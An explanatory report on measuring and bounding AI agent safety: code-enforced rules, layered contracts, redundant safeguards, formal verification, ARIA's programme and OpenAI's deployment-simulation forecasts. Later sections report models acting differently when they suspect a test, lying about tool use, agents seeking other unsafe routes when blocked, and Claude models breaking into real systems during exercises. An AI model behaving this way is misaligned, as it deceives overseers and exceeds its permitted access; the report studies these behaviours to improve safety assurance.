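| Requiring confirmation | Make the customer press a button before a cancellation |
| Using fixed wording | Show a standard summary after a cancellation |

They examined 126 requirements for an airline agent, an in-car assistant and a medical-records assistant. Code could enforce 93 of them (74%). Of these, 88 (about 95%) needed only simple mechanisms, most often a check on a tool call. The other five needed rules about the order of actions or information tracking, though some of these were also simple, such as "authenticate first".

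The share was 86% for the airline and in-car agents together, but only 60% for the medical assistant. The medical benchmark had no safety policy, so Hong and colleagues used language models and an automated hazard analysis to write one. All three agents have narrow jobs, and the share could be much lower for an agent that can browse the web and run any program.

### The effect on task success

Hong and colleagues then ran the agents with and without these rules in code. The prompt contained the full policy in both cases.

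| Agent | Model | Tasks with a violation, without rules in code | Success without rules in code | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With the rules in code, the agents never violated the enforceable requirements, because the program rejected every forbidden call. Task success rose in all four comparisons, though only the in-car and medical gains were statistically significant. GPT-5's gain on the airline test was one task out of 50. Success may have risen because a blocked call returns an error message identifying the rule it broke, so the agent can try a permitted action instead of finishing with the wrong result.

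*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reports a much worse result from another study, which used airline and retail-style tasks. One safeguard stopped 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents finished fewer than one task in 20 without a mistake or a safety violation. When the safeguard blocked one unsafe route, the agents found others, as the persistent agent's equation describes. This may partly explain why the results differ from those of Hong and colleagues, who blocked every violation they counted. Neither result is conclusive. The survey gives the evidence for seven of the field's nine main claims its lowest certainty rating, and the finding about unsafe routes comes from one study.

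### When the enforcement is wrong

A rule in code gives a guarantee only if it checks the right thing. In the airline test, Hong and colleagues added a customer ID to the cancellation tool so that the program could compare it with the ticket owner's ID. But the agent supplies the customer ID, so the comparison alone wouldn't stop an agent that mistakenly entered the owner's ID while serving somebody else. The travel company should take the ID from the customer's login, where the agent can't change it.

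Translating a written policy into exact rules can also introduce mistakes. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, only 25% to 34% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. If the company had a model write its rules, the program might enforce rules that don't match the written policy. A person therefore needs to review each rule and test it with calls it should block and calls it should allow.

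### Harms that no such rule captures

Hong and colleagues found four kinds of requirement that their mechanisms could not enforce: those that set a tone (such as a medical assistant staying neutral), forbid invented information, prescribe the order of a conversation, or depend on common sense. For example, an airline policy says that the agent should offer compensation only if the customer explicitly asks for it, but a program can't reliably tell whether "I expect you to make this right" is an explicit request.

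Developers can sometimes replace such a requirement with a cruder one that they can enforce. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation", but this will frustrate customers who ask in any other way. The travel company also gives up some convenience for enforceability when it requires a button press before every irreversible transaction.

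The button doesn't protect a customer from bad information. If the agent tells her that a fare is refundable when it isn't, she may press the button and lose her money. The company's definition treats this transaction as authorised, so the rule allows it and the failure rate doesn't count it. Hong and colleagues cite the case of Air Canada, which had to pay a customer whom its chatbot had misled.

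Harm can also build up from permitted actions. *From Admission to Invariants* (2026) proves that an agent's mix of actions can drift far from its original mix without triggering an enforced rule. The travel agent might give vouchers to 2% of complaining customers in January and 40% in June, with every voucher below the limit. A drift score could detect the change, but somebody would have to decide whether the January rate was too low or the June rate was too high.

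Blocking actions also cannot prevent harm from inaction. If the agent fails to rebook a stranded passenger before the last seat sells, there is no tool call to block. The company could add a timer that alerts staff when a request has waited too long, but the staff would still have to find the passenger a seat.

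## Combining partial bounds into a guarantee for the whole system

By now the travel company could have several partial results, such as a bound on how often its agent misreads consent, a proof about the program that guards the cancellation tool, and a figure for how often the booking system mishandles a valid request. Its customers want to know how often the whole system makes irreversible transactions they didn't authorise. Whether the company can calculate that rate depends on how the parts are connected and whether they fail at the same time.

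### Contracts between the parts

An *assume-guarantee contract* specifies what one part of a system needs from its surroundings (the assumption) and what the part ensures, with a stated probability, when that assumption holds (the guarantee). Engineers chain contracts by making each part's guarantee satisfy the next part's assumption.

Bensalem and colleagues propose three such contracts, which they call layers, for an agent. Their example is a care-home robot that a caregiver sends to visit three residents.

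| Layer | What it checks | Care-home robot | Travel agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | The plan matches the request and obeys policy | No visits during rest periods | The customer agreed to this particular cancellation |
| Operating conditions | The surroundings are ones in which the agent may act | Skip Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way | The customer is logged in and the fare data is current |
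| Execution | The action stays safe while it happens | Stop when a resident steps into the corridor | The system cancels that booking, and only once |

The middle layer can restrict the agent instead of stopping it. The robot may use a dim corridor if it slows down, and the travel agent could still answer questions while the fare data is out of date.

A chain of contracts supports a guarantee for the whole system only if each layer's assumptions match what the earlier layers guarantee. Suppose the first layer guarantees that the customer agreed to cancel "a booking", and the third assumes that she agreed to cancel the booking now open on the system. Both contracts could hold every time and the agent could still cancel the wrong trip. Somebody has to compare the wording of the contracts, because combining their probabilities would not reveal the mismatch.

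### When every requirement must hold

The *chain rule* gives the exact probability that all three layers hold, where the vertical bar means "given that":

P(all hold) = P(intent) × P(conditions | intent) × P(execution | intent and conditions)

The second factor counts only the tasks in which the first layer held, and the third counts only those in which the first two did. If the company knows each layer's overall success rate but not these conditional ones, it can use the *Fréchet bound*:

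P(all hold) ≥ P(intent) + P(conditions) + P(execution) − 2

This is the worst case, in which no two failures ever fall in the same task, so the failure rates simply add up.

Suppose three layers hold with probabilities of 0.99, 0.995 and 0.999. If they fail independently, all three hold with probability 0.99 × 0.995 × 0.999, or about 0.98406. The Fréchet lower bound, which doesn't assume independence, is 0.984. The two are close because rare independent failures seldom coincide. If the failures overlap as much as possible, the probability rises to 0.99. In a million tasks, at least one layer therefore fails in 10,000 to 16,000 of them on average.

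If the company knows nothing about how the failures of the three layers overlap, their failure rates must therefore add up to no more than its limit of 1 in 100,000. Improving the other layers cannot make the whole system safer than its weakest layer.

Conditional rates can make a bigger difference when failures are common. For the robot, Bensalem and colleagues assume success rates of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, which give a Fréchet bound of 0.77 and a probability of 0.787 under independence. If the first layer removes many of the plans that would have made later layers fail, those layers might succeed at rates of 0.94 and 0.96 on the remaining plans, and the chain rule gives 0.857. These figures are illustrative, and the paper doesn't measure whether such filtering happens.

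The paper presents one of its formulas as a lower bound on safety, but it is an upper bound and so can't support a safety claim. The formula adds the probability of each pair of layers failing together to the Fréchet bound. As a result, it counts a run as safe when all three layers fail. In the paper's example, the formula gives 0.830, while the exact figure for the same inputs is 0.826.

Combining test results also lowers confidence. If the company has a 95% upper bound for each layer, the chance that all three bounds are correct may be only 85%. To keep 95% overall, it could allow each bound a third of the 5% error, which raises the bound after n clean runs from 3/n to 4.1/n. The three then add up to 12.3/n, so a limit of 1 in 100,000 would take about 1.2 million clean runs of each layer, compared with 300,000 of the whole agent. Splitting the system up is worthwhile only if the parts are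 much cheaper to test than the whole, or if the company can prove some of them correct and use its entire error budget for the rest.

### When any one safeguard is enough

The arithmetic changes completely when several safeguards could each stop the same harm. Suppose one model reviews every cancellation the agent attempts, a second model reviews it again, and a program checks for a confirmation message. They miss 1%, 0.5% and 0.1% of unauthorised attempts. Harm now requires all three to fail. If they fail independently, the probability is

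0.01 × 0.005 × 0.001 = 5 in 100 million

If every attempt that gets past the program also gets past both models, the probability that an attempt gets past all three is 1 in 1,000, the same as the failure rate of the best safeguard alone.

| Probability that the system fails | Three requirements, all needed | Three safeguards, one enough |
|---|---|---|
| Failures never coincide | 1.6% | 0 |
| Failures are independent | 1.594% | 0.000005% |
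| Failures overlap as much as possible | 1% | 0.1% |

Overlap makes the result slightly better in the middle column and much worse in the last. If the agent attempts 1,000 unauthorised transactions a year, independent safeguards would let one through every 20,000 years on average, while fully overlapping ones would let one through every year.

Even a small weakness shared by all three safeguards makes the system fail far more often than it would if their failures were independent. If 1 attempt in 10,000 takes a form that none of the safeguards detects, the system's failure rate is about 1 in 10,000, or 2,000 times the product of the three individual failure rates. Cutting each safeguard's failure rate on other attempts tenfold would barely change the system's rate.

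Dalrymple and colleagues use the multiplication rule too. If two redundant components each fail at most once in n uses, and they fail independently, they will fail together at most once in n² uses. One of their examples is a group of different AI models that look for malicious inputs, though it is doubtful that such models fail independently.

The company can measure the dependence directly by testing the second safeguard on attempts that the first one missed. In 10,000 deliberate attempts, the first safeguard would miss about 100. If the second failed independently, it would miss 0.5 of those on average. If it misses 20, the two fail together in 1 attempt in 500, not 1 in 20,000. But that would leave only 20 attempts for testing the third safeguard, so a tight bound on all three failing together needs a far larger test.

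### Why safeguards built on similar models fail together

Bensalem and colleagues point out that when several layers use the same language model, an adversarial prompt or unfamiliar input can defeat all of them at once. Using different models only partly helps, because leading models learn from much of the same data. The safeguards also all read the same plan. If a customer writes "fine, go ahead" about a seat change and the agent takes it as consent to cancel, a reviewing model that reads the same conversation may make the same mistake. The argument is plausible, but the paper reports no measurement of how often different models' errors coincide.

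Under positive correlation, assuming independence makes the bound pessimistic for layers that must all hold, as the middle column of the table shows, but far too optimistic for redundant safeguards. The paper's claim that the assumption makes the bounds pessimistic is therefore true only for the first case.

It is better to pair a reviewing model with a safeguard that doesn't read the conversation. For the robot, the suggested safeguard is a controller that limits force and speed using a separate model of how the machine moves. The travel company has its confirmation button and could add a server-side limit on refunds. These safeguards can also share weaknesses. If the button and the refund limit rely on the same login service, one fault there could disable both.

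### Does an agent need exactly three layers?

Bensalem and colleagues claim that three layers are structurally required because the information each one needs becomes available at a different time. A system can check a request against policy before it has observed anything. It can check operating conditions only once it has observed its surroundings, and it can check whether an action is going safely only while the action is happening. They consider each way of merging two layers and conclude that the merged design either leaves something unchecked or "implicitly reconstruct[s]" the three stages inside one component.

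That second outcome makes the claim very hard to refute, because even a single program that checks consent, then the state of the booking, then the tool call would count as three layers with hidden boundaries. So the argument supports checking at three different times, which is sensible, but not building three separate components. The reason to make boundaries explicit is that an auditor can't measure a hidden check separately.

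The travel agent also fits the scheme badly. The first layer has to approve the plan before the agent observes the world, on the grounds that actions are often irreversible. But a customer can't agree to a particular cancellation until the agent has looked up the fee, and looking it up harms nobody. One guard placed just before the cancellation tool could check both the customer's consent and the state of the booking. The case for approving the plan first is stronger for a robot, which may hurt someone while gathering the information needed to judge whether the plan is safe.

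One of the alternative views the paper addresses is that developers could train safety into the model end to end. The researchers welcome such training but doubt that it can replace contracts, because certifiers need claims they can check separately. This is a reason to prefer layers for certification, but it doesn't show that a layered agent does less harm than a well-trained one.

Another view is that safety guarantees should be yes-or-no. The researchers agree where that is achievable, but they consider it ill-defined for a whole system because language models behave randomly and sensors are noisy. For a narrow enough event, though, a guard like the travel company's does give a yes-or-no guarantee. The researchers also cite Agent-C, which forces an agent to obey rules about the order of its actions and achieved perfect conformance on retail and airline benchmarks. They argue that Agent-C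 covers only the intent layer, though that layer may be most of what matters on a benchmark for booking agents.

Three checks in a row may be too slow for a fast control loop, so the proposal covers only agents with time to plan, such as a booking agent. Usefulness is a larger problem than speed, since a layer that blocked every action would satisfy any safety contract. The researchers cite VeriGuard, a system that stopped nearly all attacks without much loss of task success, but they acknowledge that their framework has no theory of the trade-off between safety and usefulness. For agents that take instructions from other agents, the framework would also need a layer that traces each instruction back to a person.

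### World model, specification and verifier

The three layers still leave open how to obtain each probability. Dalrymple and colleagues propose calculating it with an approach called Guaranteed Safe AI, which has three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the agent's actions affect its surroundings, a *specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* shows how far the agent meets the specification according to the world model.

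Their definition sets a condition for each component:

- The specification encodes society's limits on risk, ideally chosen through public deliberation.
- The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the agent meets the specification relative to the world model.
- The world model covers every future effect that matters to the specification, and where possible overestimates the danger when it can't be exact.

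The guarantee may be a proof that the agent never violates the specification, an upper bound on the probability that it does, or an estimate of such a bound that approaches the correct value with more computation. The last kind is much weaker, because whoever stops the computation may not know how far off the estimate still is.

Each component has a scale from weaker to stronger versions. This table gives three points on each.

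| Component | Weaker | Intermediate | Stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification covers every possible world |
| Specification (0–7) | 2: ordinary language that an AI interprets | 4: formal logic in which neural networks recognise some concepts | 7: everything people want, in every context |
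| Verifier (0–10) | 2: a standard set of tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 9: a sound bound on the probability of failure |

A level 10 verifier adds a proof short enough for people to read. Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above, where a finite search at least shows how much it left uncovered. The travel company's 10,000 tests are around level 2. A proof about its guard program would be level 9, but it would cover only a level 3 specification, a hand-written rule about one limited property.

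An error in the world model weakens even a perfect proof. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, an agent that provably meets its specification over n steps in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n

The arithmetic is the same as for failures per step, so with ten-step tasks the company's limit again requires an ε of about 1 in a million. Someone still has to show, with evidence about the real booking system, that ε is that small.

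### A bound from many theories at once

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, work with many world models instead of one. They compare these to a committee whose members hold different theories, all compatible with the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. Averaging the members' estimates of harm could drown out a correct minority. Acting on the highest estimate would be safe, but a single paranoid member could then veto everything. So the method listens to the most worried member whose theory is still plausible:

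1. Give each theory a prior probability, then update it according to how well the theory predicted the data. The result is its *posterior* probability.
2. Rank the theories from most to least plausible.
3. Keep each theory whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and all the theories above it.
4. Take the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory gives to the proposed action.
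5. Block the action if this exceeds the limit.

Suppose the travel agent is about to cancel a booking, and four theories give different estimates of how often customers who write "fine, go ahead" have agreed to the cancellation. Let α be 1%.

| Theory | Posterior | Share of the running total | Kept? | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 100% | Yes | 0.1% |
| B | 8% | 8.2% | Yes | 2% |
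| C | 1.5% | 1.5% | Yes | 30% |
| D | 0.5% | 0.5% | No | 80% |

The average over all four theories, weighted by plausibility, is 1.1%, while the cautious bound is 30%. With a limit of 5%, a safeguard would allow the cancellation if it used the average and block it if it used the bound.

The bound holds at every step, with probability at least 1 − δ, if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory. The proof shows that the true theory's posterior has at most a δ chance of ever falling below δ times its prior, for the same reason that a gambler in a fair game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever multiplying her money by 20. As long as the posterior stays above that level, the true theory stays on the committee, because α is lower still. If the four theories started out equally plausible, an α of 1% makes the bound hold with a probability of almost 96%.

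With a million equally plausible theories, the same calculation for 95% requires an α below 5 in 100 million. The committee then has to readmit theories far less plausible than D, and some of them will predict disaster from almost any action. Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler result for independent data, using the theory with the highest product of posterior and probability of harm, which in the example is again C. This bound becomes valid after enough data, but the theorem doesn't give the amount.

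In a small game used to test the method, an agent had up to 25 turns to choose among ten options with random payoffs, and an explosion ended the game if a payoff was too high. There were 1,024 possible theories, so a 95% guarantee needs an α below about 1 in 20,000. With α close to zero, the safeguard rejected nearly every action. At intermediate values it performed much like the plain average, sometimes with more explosions and less reward. At high values it usually underestimated the danger of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. The experiment therefore gives little reason yet to prefer the bound to the average, except for someone willing to give up most of the agent's usefulness.

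The game also shows how the risk allowed for each action adds up. Even a safeguard that used the true theory allowed many explosions when its limit was a 10% chance of explosion per action, since 25 actions at that limit would cause an explosion 93% of the time.

The guarantee depends on the true theory being among the candidates. Even if it is, the data may not distinguish actual harm from recorded harm. "The customer was harmed" and "the system recorded a complaint" predict the same data as long as the records are accurate, so the data provide no evidence for the first theory over the second. An agent that deleted complaints would look harmless under the second. With a small enough α, the safeguard keeps both theories under consideration and can block the first attempt at tampering if the true theory treats tampering as a harm. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to compute the posteriors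 for realistic theories, and how to stop an agent from finding loopholes in a neural network that approximates them.

### Wrong models, vague harms and long proofs

Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used a verification tool on the software of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. The tool could show that bugs in the code would not cause a failure, but it did not cover defective transistors or the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about 20% of the risk, so even perfect code would leave most of it.

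The essay adds that nobody can build the model for many of the threats that most worry AI researchers. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Predicting exactly how a new virus would affect a person might require simulating some 36 trillion cells for years. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by FAR.AI, makes the same objection about biology.

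A commenter on Dickson's essay replied that Dickson criticises a more extreme proposal than the one Dalrymple and colleagues made. The commenter is partly right. Their near-term examples include DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens, which requires a list of sequences but no simulated bodies. However, in the same paper Dalrymple and colleagues also imagine an AI that verifies whether the risk from any given sequence is below a set bound, which does require modelling the biology.

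Dalrymple and colleagues have more general replies. A world model can include its own uncertainty, so a poor model gives a weak guarantee instead of a false one. Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a model at least makes them explicit, so others can challenge them. They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated plans to harm people, the world must be predictable enough to model. This last reply is less convincing, because a verifier has to cover every plan that might work, not just the one an attacker needs.

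Harm is hard to specify even with a perfect model. One definition in the paper counts an event as harmful if it caused an outcome worse than a default and some alternative would have led to a better one. Suppose the travel agent books a $900 ticket when a $600 ticket was available. The agent harmed the customer if the default is the cheapest suitable fare, but probably not if the default is no trip at all. The researchers call the definition a starting point. They suggest using several specifications at once, choosing conservative ones, or specifying the behaviour of the whole system where its parts are too hard to define. For example, a specification can require a car to avoid collisions even though nobody can define perfect object recognition. They add that most other approaches to safety need a specification too.

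Proponents expect AI to write the long proofs. People wouldn't need to understand a proof, because a few hundred lines of trusted code can check it. In a reply to Dickson on LessWrong, a co-author of *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects* accepted most of the specific criticisms but predicted that AI systems would become much better at mathematics within a decade. Progress since then has supported that prediction. This progress helps with finding proofs, but it doesn't show that a world model is right.

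There may also be no short proof of any interesting property of a neural network. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark describes a workaround in which a program extracts the algorithm a network has learned, rewrites it as ordinary code and proves the code correct. Tegmark's example, which he calls a toy, is a network that adds numbers. Nobody has done this for a model that can interpret a vague instruction such as "just sort it out".

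### What ARIA changed

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple designed for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

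In November 2025 ARIA cancelled an £18 million competition to develop specialised AI for the programme and redirected the money to software tools for writing and checking proofs. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that recent models had repeatedly exceeded his expectations, and that many of the capabilities the competition would have funded now seemed likely to arrive anyway. ARIA later dropped a planned second round of projects on AI control of physical systems. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not release high-risk models openly.

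Nora Ammann succeeded Dalrymple, who became a technical adviser. The revised thesis, which Ammann set out in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026, gives a technical reason for the change and a political one, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. It has since put £22 million into eight projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android devices.

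Cybersecurity suits formal proof better than biology does, because the thing to verify is itself a program. Ammann cites seL4, the verified core of an operating system, which withstood sustained attack by professional testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people aboard. The effort of proving such software correct has historically risen steeply with its size, and ARIA expects AI to reduce that effort. Under the terms on its *Safeguarded AI* funding page, teams must state their assumptions, and a separate team attacks each verified system.

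ARIA attributes the shift to the speed of AI progress and the state of politics, and it still hopes to reach energy grids and supply chains later. It has not conceded that world models are infeasible. But the shift moves money towards problems where Dickson agrees that proofs work, and away from the gatekeeper that was meant to verify an AI's effects on the world. The most likely benefit for the travel company is a cheaper and more trustworthy guard program.

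## Checking that test results predict behaviour in use

Suppose the travel company completes 300,000 clean runs on requests from last year's records. Its bound of 1 in 100,000 then applies to last year's requests, and this year's may differ.

If no kind of situation is more than w times as common in use as in testing, and the agent handles each kind as it did in the tests, then

failure rate in use ≤ w × failure rate in tests

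If group bookings make up 1% of the test requests but 5% of real ones during an airline strike, w is 5 and the bound loosens to 5 in 100,000. If the tests contain no group bookings, w is infinite and there is no bound. An agent that mishandled one group booking in 200 would then cause 250 harmful events in a million tasks during the strike.

Tools can also change while the agent behaves as before. If an airline alters its "hold" command so that it issues a ticket after an hour, an agent that used to reserve seats harmlessly will start buying them. Customers also adapt. Once a few discover that saying "I've already confirmed this" gets them served faster, others will copy them, and a phrase that appeared in one test in 10,000 could turn up in one real conversation in 20, making w 500 for that phrase. The model may also recognise when it is being tested and behave better than it does with customers.

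### Replaying real conversations with a new model

One way to find out how much such differences matter is to forecast a model's failure rates before release and compare them with what happens afterwards. OpenAI published a method for this, called Deployment Simulation, in June 2026. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

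1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the judge's instructions for each kind, and count. The share of replies that the judge flags is the forecast.
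5. After release, run the same judge on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The travel company could use conversations with version 3.1 of its agent to forecast how version 3.2 will behave, without inventing any customers.

OpenAI's researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, of which eleven were forbidden or harmful content, such as hate, and nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a tool. GPT-5 Thinking judged the conversations. The sample left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from companies that build their own products on OpenAI's models, so it included no agents like the travel company's.

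For GPT-5.4, the team registered three hypotheses in advance. The first was that the forecasts would be more accurate than assuming no change from the previous model. The second was that they would be more accurate than estimates from OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The third was that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies.

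The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before any of its members looked at the outcomes. OpenAI could not have used these final forecasts to decide whether to release the model.

### What the forecasts got right and wrong

The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. Among the content categories that the difficult prompts also covered, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts predicted seven (54%). Nine of the 13 came from earlier releases, for which the researchers already had the outcomes. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where no model had given an unsafe answer,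 so the prompts could not predict any change. Over all 27 changes, large and small, the simulation predicted the direction of 20 and the difficult prompts predicted 16.

Forecasting the actual rates was harder. The median error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), but some errors were much larger. These are five of the 20 results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

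| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's rate (the "no change" forecast) | Simulation's forecast | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

*Calculator hacking* means using the web browser tool as a calculator while pretending to have done a search. The forecast for this behaviour was too low by a factor of 21, whereas assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

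The simulation did not beat the "no change" forecast overall. The registered test scored each forecast by how improbable the actual counts were under it. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but worse on average, with a p-value of 0.66. If neither method were better, the simulation would do at least this well about two-thirds of the time. The average depends heavily on a few common behaviours. Leaving out fabricated facts would put the simulation ahead, and leaving out lying about tools would put it much further behind.

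Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation predicted better than an assumption of "no change" in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. This is encouraging, because large changes matter most for a decision about release. But developers learn which rates changed a lot only after release, so they can't use the simulation for those categories and assume "no change" for the rest.

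The simulation scored better than the difficult prompts in six of nine categories, with a p-value of 0.047. The team found two mistakes after seeing the outcomes, so this isn't a clean confirmation. One mistake had made the difficult prompts look worse than they were, and the other had done the same to "no change". Correcting them raised the p-value for the difficult prompts from 0.006 to 0.047 and weakened the result against "no change", which previously had a p-value of 0.20.

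The audit of real conversations with GPT-5.4 found no new kind of misbehaviour, as the team had predicted. In 700,000 conversations, a behaviour at the threshold rate would appear about 20 times on average, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. However, this calculation assumes that the audit never misses a behaviour that occurs ten times or more. The only evidence for this is that the audit would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 introduced it.

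None of these forecasts is an upper bound. For GPT-5.4, 12 of the 20 were too low, five of them by more than a factor of two. Multiplying every forecast by 4 would have made 19 of them at least as high as the actual rates, but nobody knows whether the same margin would work for the next model. OpenAI also doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. If the travel company's customers send five messages per task, its limit of 1 in 100,000 tasks is one in 500,000 messages, which is below that rate.

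Another problem is that the same judge produces both the forecast and the "actual" rate, so comparing them can't reveal errors that affect both. If the judge misses half of all fabricated facts, both figures will be half the true rate and the forecast will look perfect.

### Where the errors came from

To separate the sources of error, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the conversations were the same as in real use, so any remaining gap had to come from the simulation. Comparing this replay with the one based on GPT-5.2's conversations isolated the effect of differences in what users wrote.

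Most of the large errors came from the simulation. If it had reproduced the real system perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. For calculator hacking, the simulation alone therefore accounted for a factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from that used to serve ChatGPT's users, and they have since fixed this. Tools that depend on the outside world, such as web search, are harder to reproduce.

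The small effect of changes in users' messages is reassuring, but the models studied were successive versions of one chatbot. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the forecasts would remain accurate after a big change in what a model can do.

### Replaying an agent's work

Replaying one reply is not enough for an agent, which may call hundreds of tools before it finishes. Letting an unreleased agent repeat old tasks on live systems could also cause the very harm that the test is meant to forecast. OpenAI's researchers therefore had a second model imitate the tools. They tried this on about 120,000 runs in which OpenAI's own staff had used its coding agent, and gave the imitating model four aids:

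- the original run, so that a repeated call could get the same answer, including any error message
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, on which it could run commands
- a database of past tool calls and their responses
- read-only access to network services

They then showed GPT-5.4 pairs of runs, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. Without the aids, it mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all four aids, it did so 49.5% of the time, which is no better than guessing. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's runs with GPT-5.4, the rates of misbehaviour roughly matched the real ones. They also forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more in most categories, but this part of the study tested the simulation's realism, not the accuracy of that forecast.

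For the travel company, the difficulty begins when the new agent acts differently from the old one. If version 3.1 quoted a cancellation fee and version 3.2 cancels the booking, the old run doesn't show how the airline would have replied to the cancellation. The imitating model has to generate that reply itself in the runs that matter most.

### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside auditors have no access to OpenAI's conversations, so the researchers repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to share their chats. The predictions were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 when using OpenAI's own recent data. In 64% of cases, predictions based on WildChat also correctly identified which of two models would do better on a given behaviour.

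*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found that public chat data was much worse at predicting the behaviours most relevant to agents. Errors were about 37 times larger for six such categories, including lying about tools and claiming to have finished work, than for the rest. Most WildChat conversations are short and involve no tools. Hiding the model's reasoning from the judge, as an outside auditor would usually have to, made less difference, raising the average error for misaligned behaviours from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0.

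### When the model recognises the test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. Replayed conversations reduce it because real people wrote them. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of the real ones and 5.1% of the replayed ones as tests. It labelled at least 98.9% of the conversations in every group of conventional tests as tests. Those conversations often contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

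Newer models raise the possibility more often without being asked. In one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). (UK AISI is the UK AI Security Institute.)

The formula with w shows how much such a figure could loosen a bound. Suppose the travel agent suspected it was being tested in 96% of its 300,000 clean runs and never suspects this with real customers. Runs without suspicion then make up 4% of the tests and 100% of real use, so w is 25. In effect, only the 12,000 test runs without suspicion count, and the bound loosens from 1 in 100,000 to 25 in 100,000, or from 10 harmful events a year to 250.

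This is the worst case. A model may consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it, and a model that does believe it may still behave as usual. The original bound still holds if the agent suspects a test equally often in both settings, or if suspicion doesn't change its behaviour.

There is some evidence that models behave differently when they know they are being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported that models did more covert harm when researchers removed their awareness of being tested, and less when researchers added it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, LessWrong contributor peralice (2026) gave Claude models a coding task that invited cheating. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but cut the earlier Fable 5.1's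 rate only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on a single task, and peralice calls the results tentative. If they hold up, a bound based on benchmark results could be roughly right for one model and about five times too low for its successor.

Suspicion may also be most common in tests of the most dangerous situations. An earlier model, Mythos Preview, privately considered in about 29% of runs that it might be in a test, with peaks in tests of resistance to shutdown and of high autonomy, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. A company that discarded the runs in which a model suspected a test would lose much of its evidence about those situations.

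### Tests that reached real systems

A model can also behave worse because it believes it is being tested. In the four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems, the models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left it open. All four exercises came from the same outside partner. Each required the model to retrieve a piece of secret data from a fictional target, and none specified which systems were off limits.

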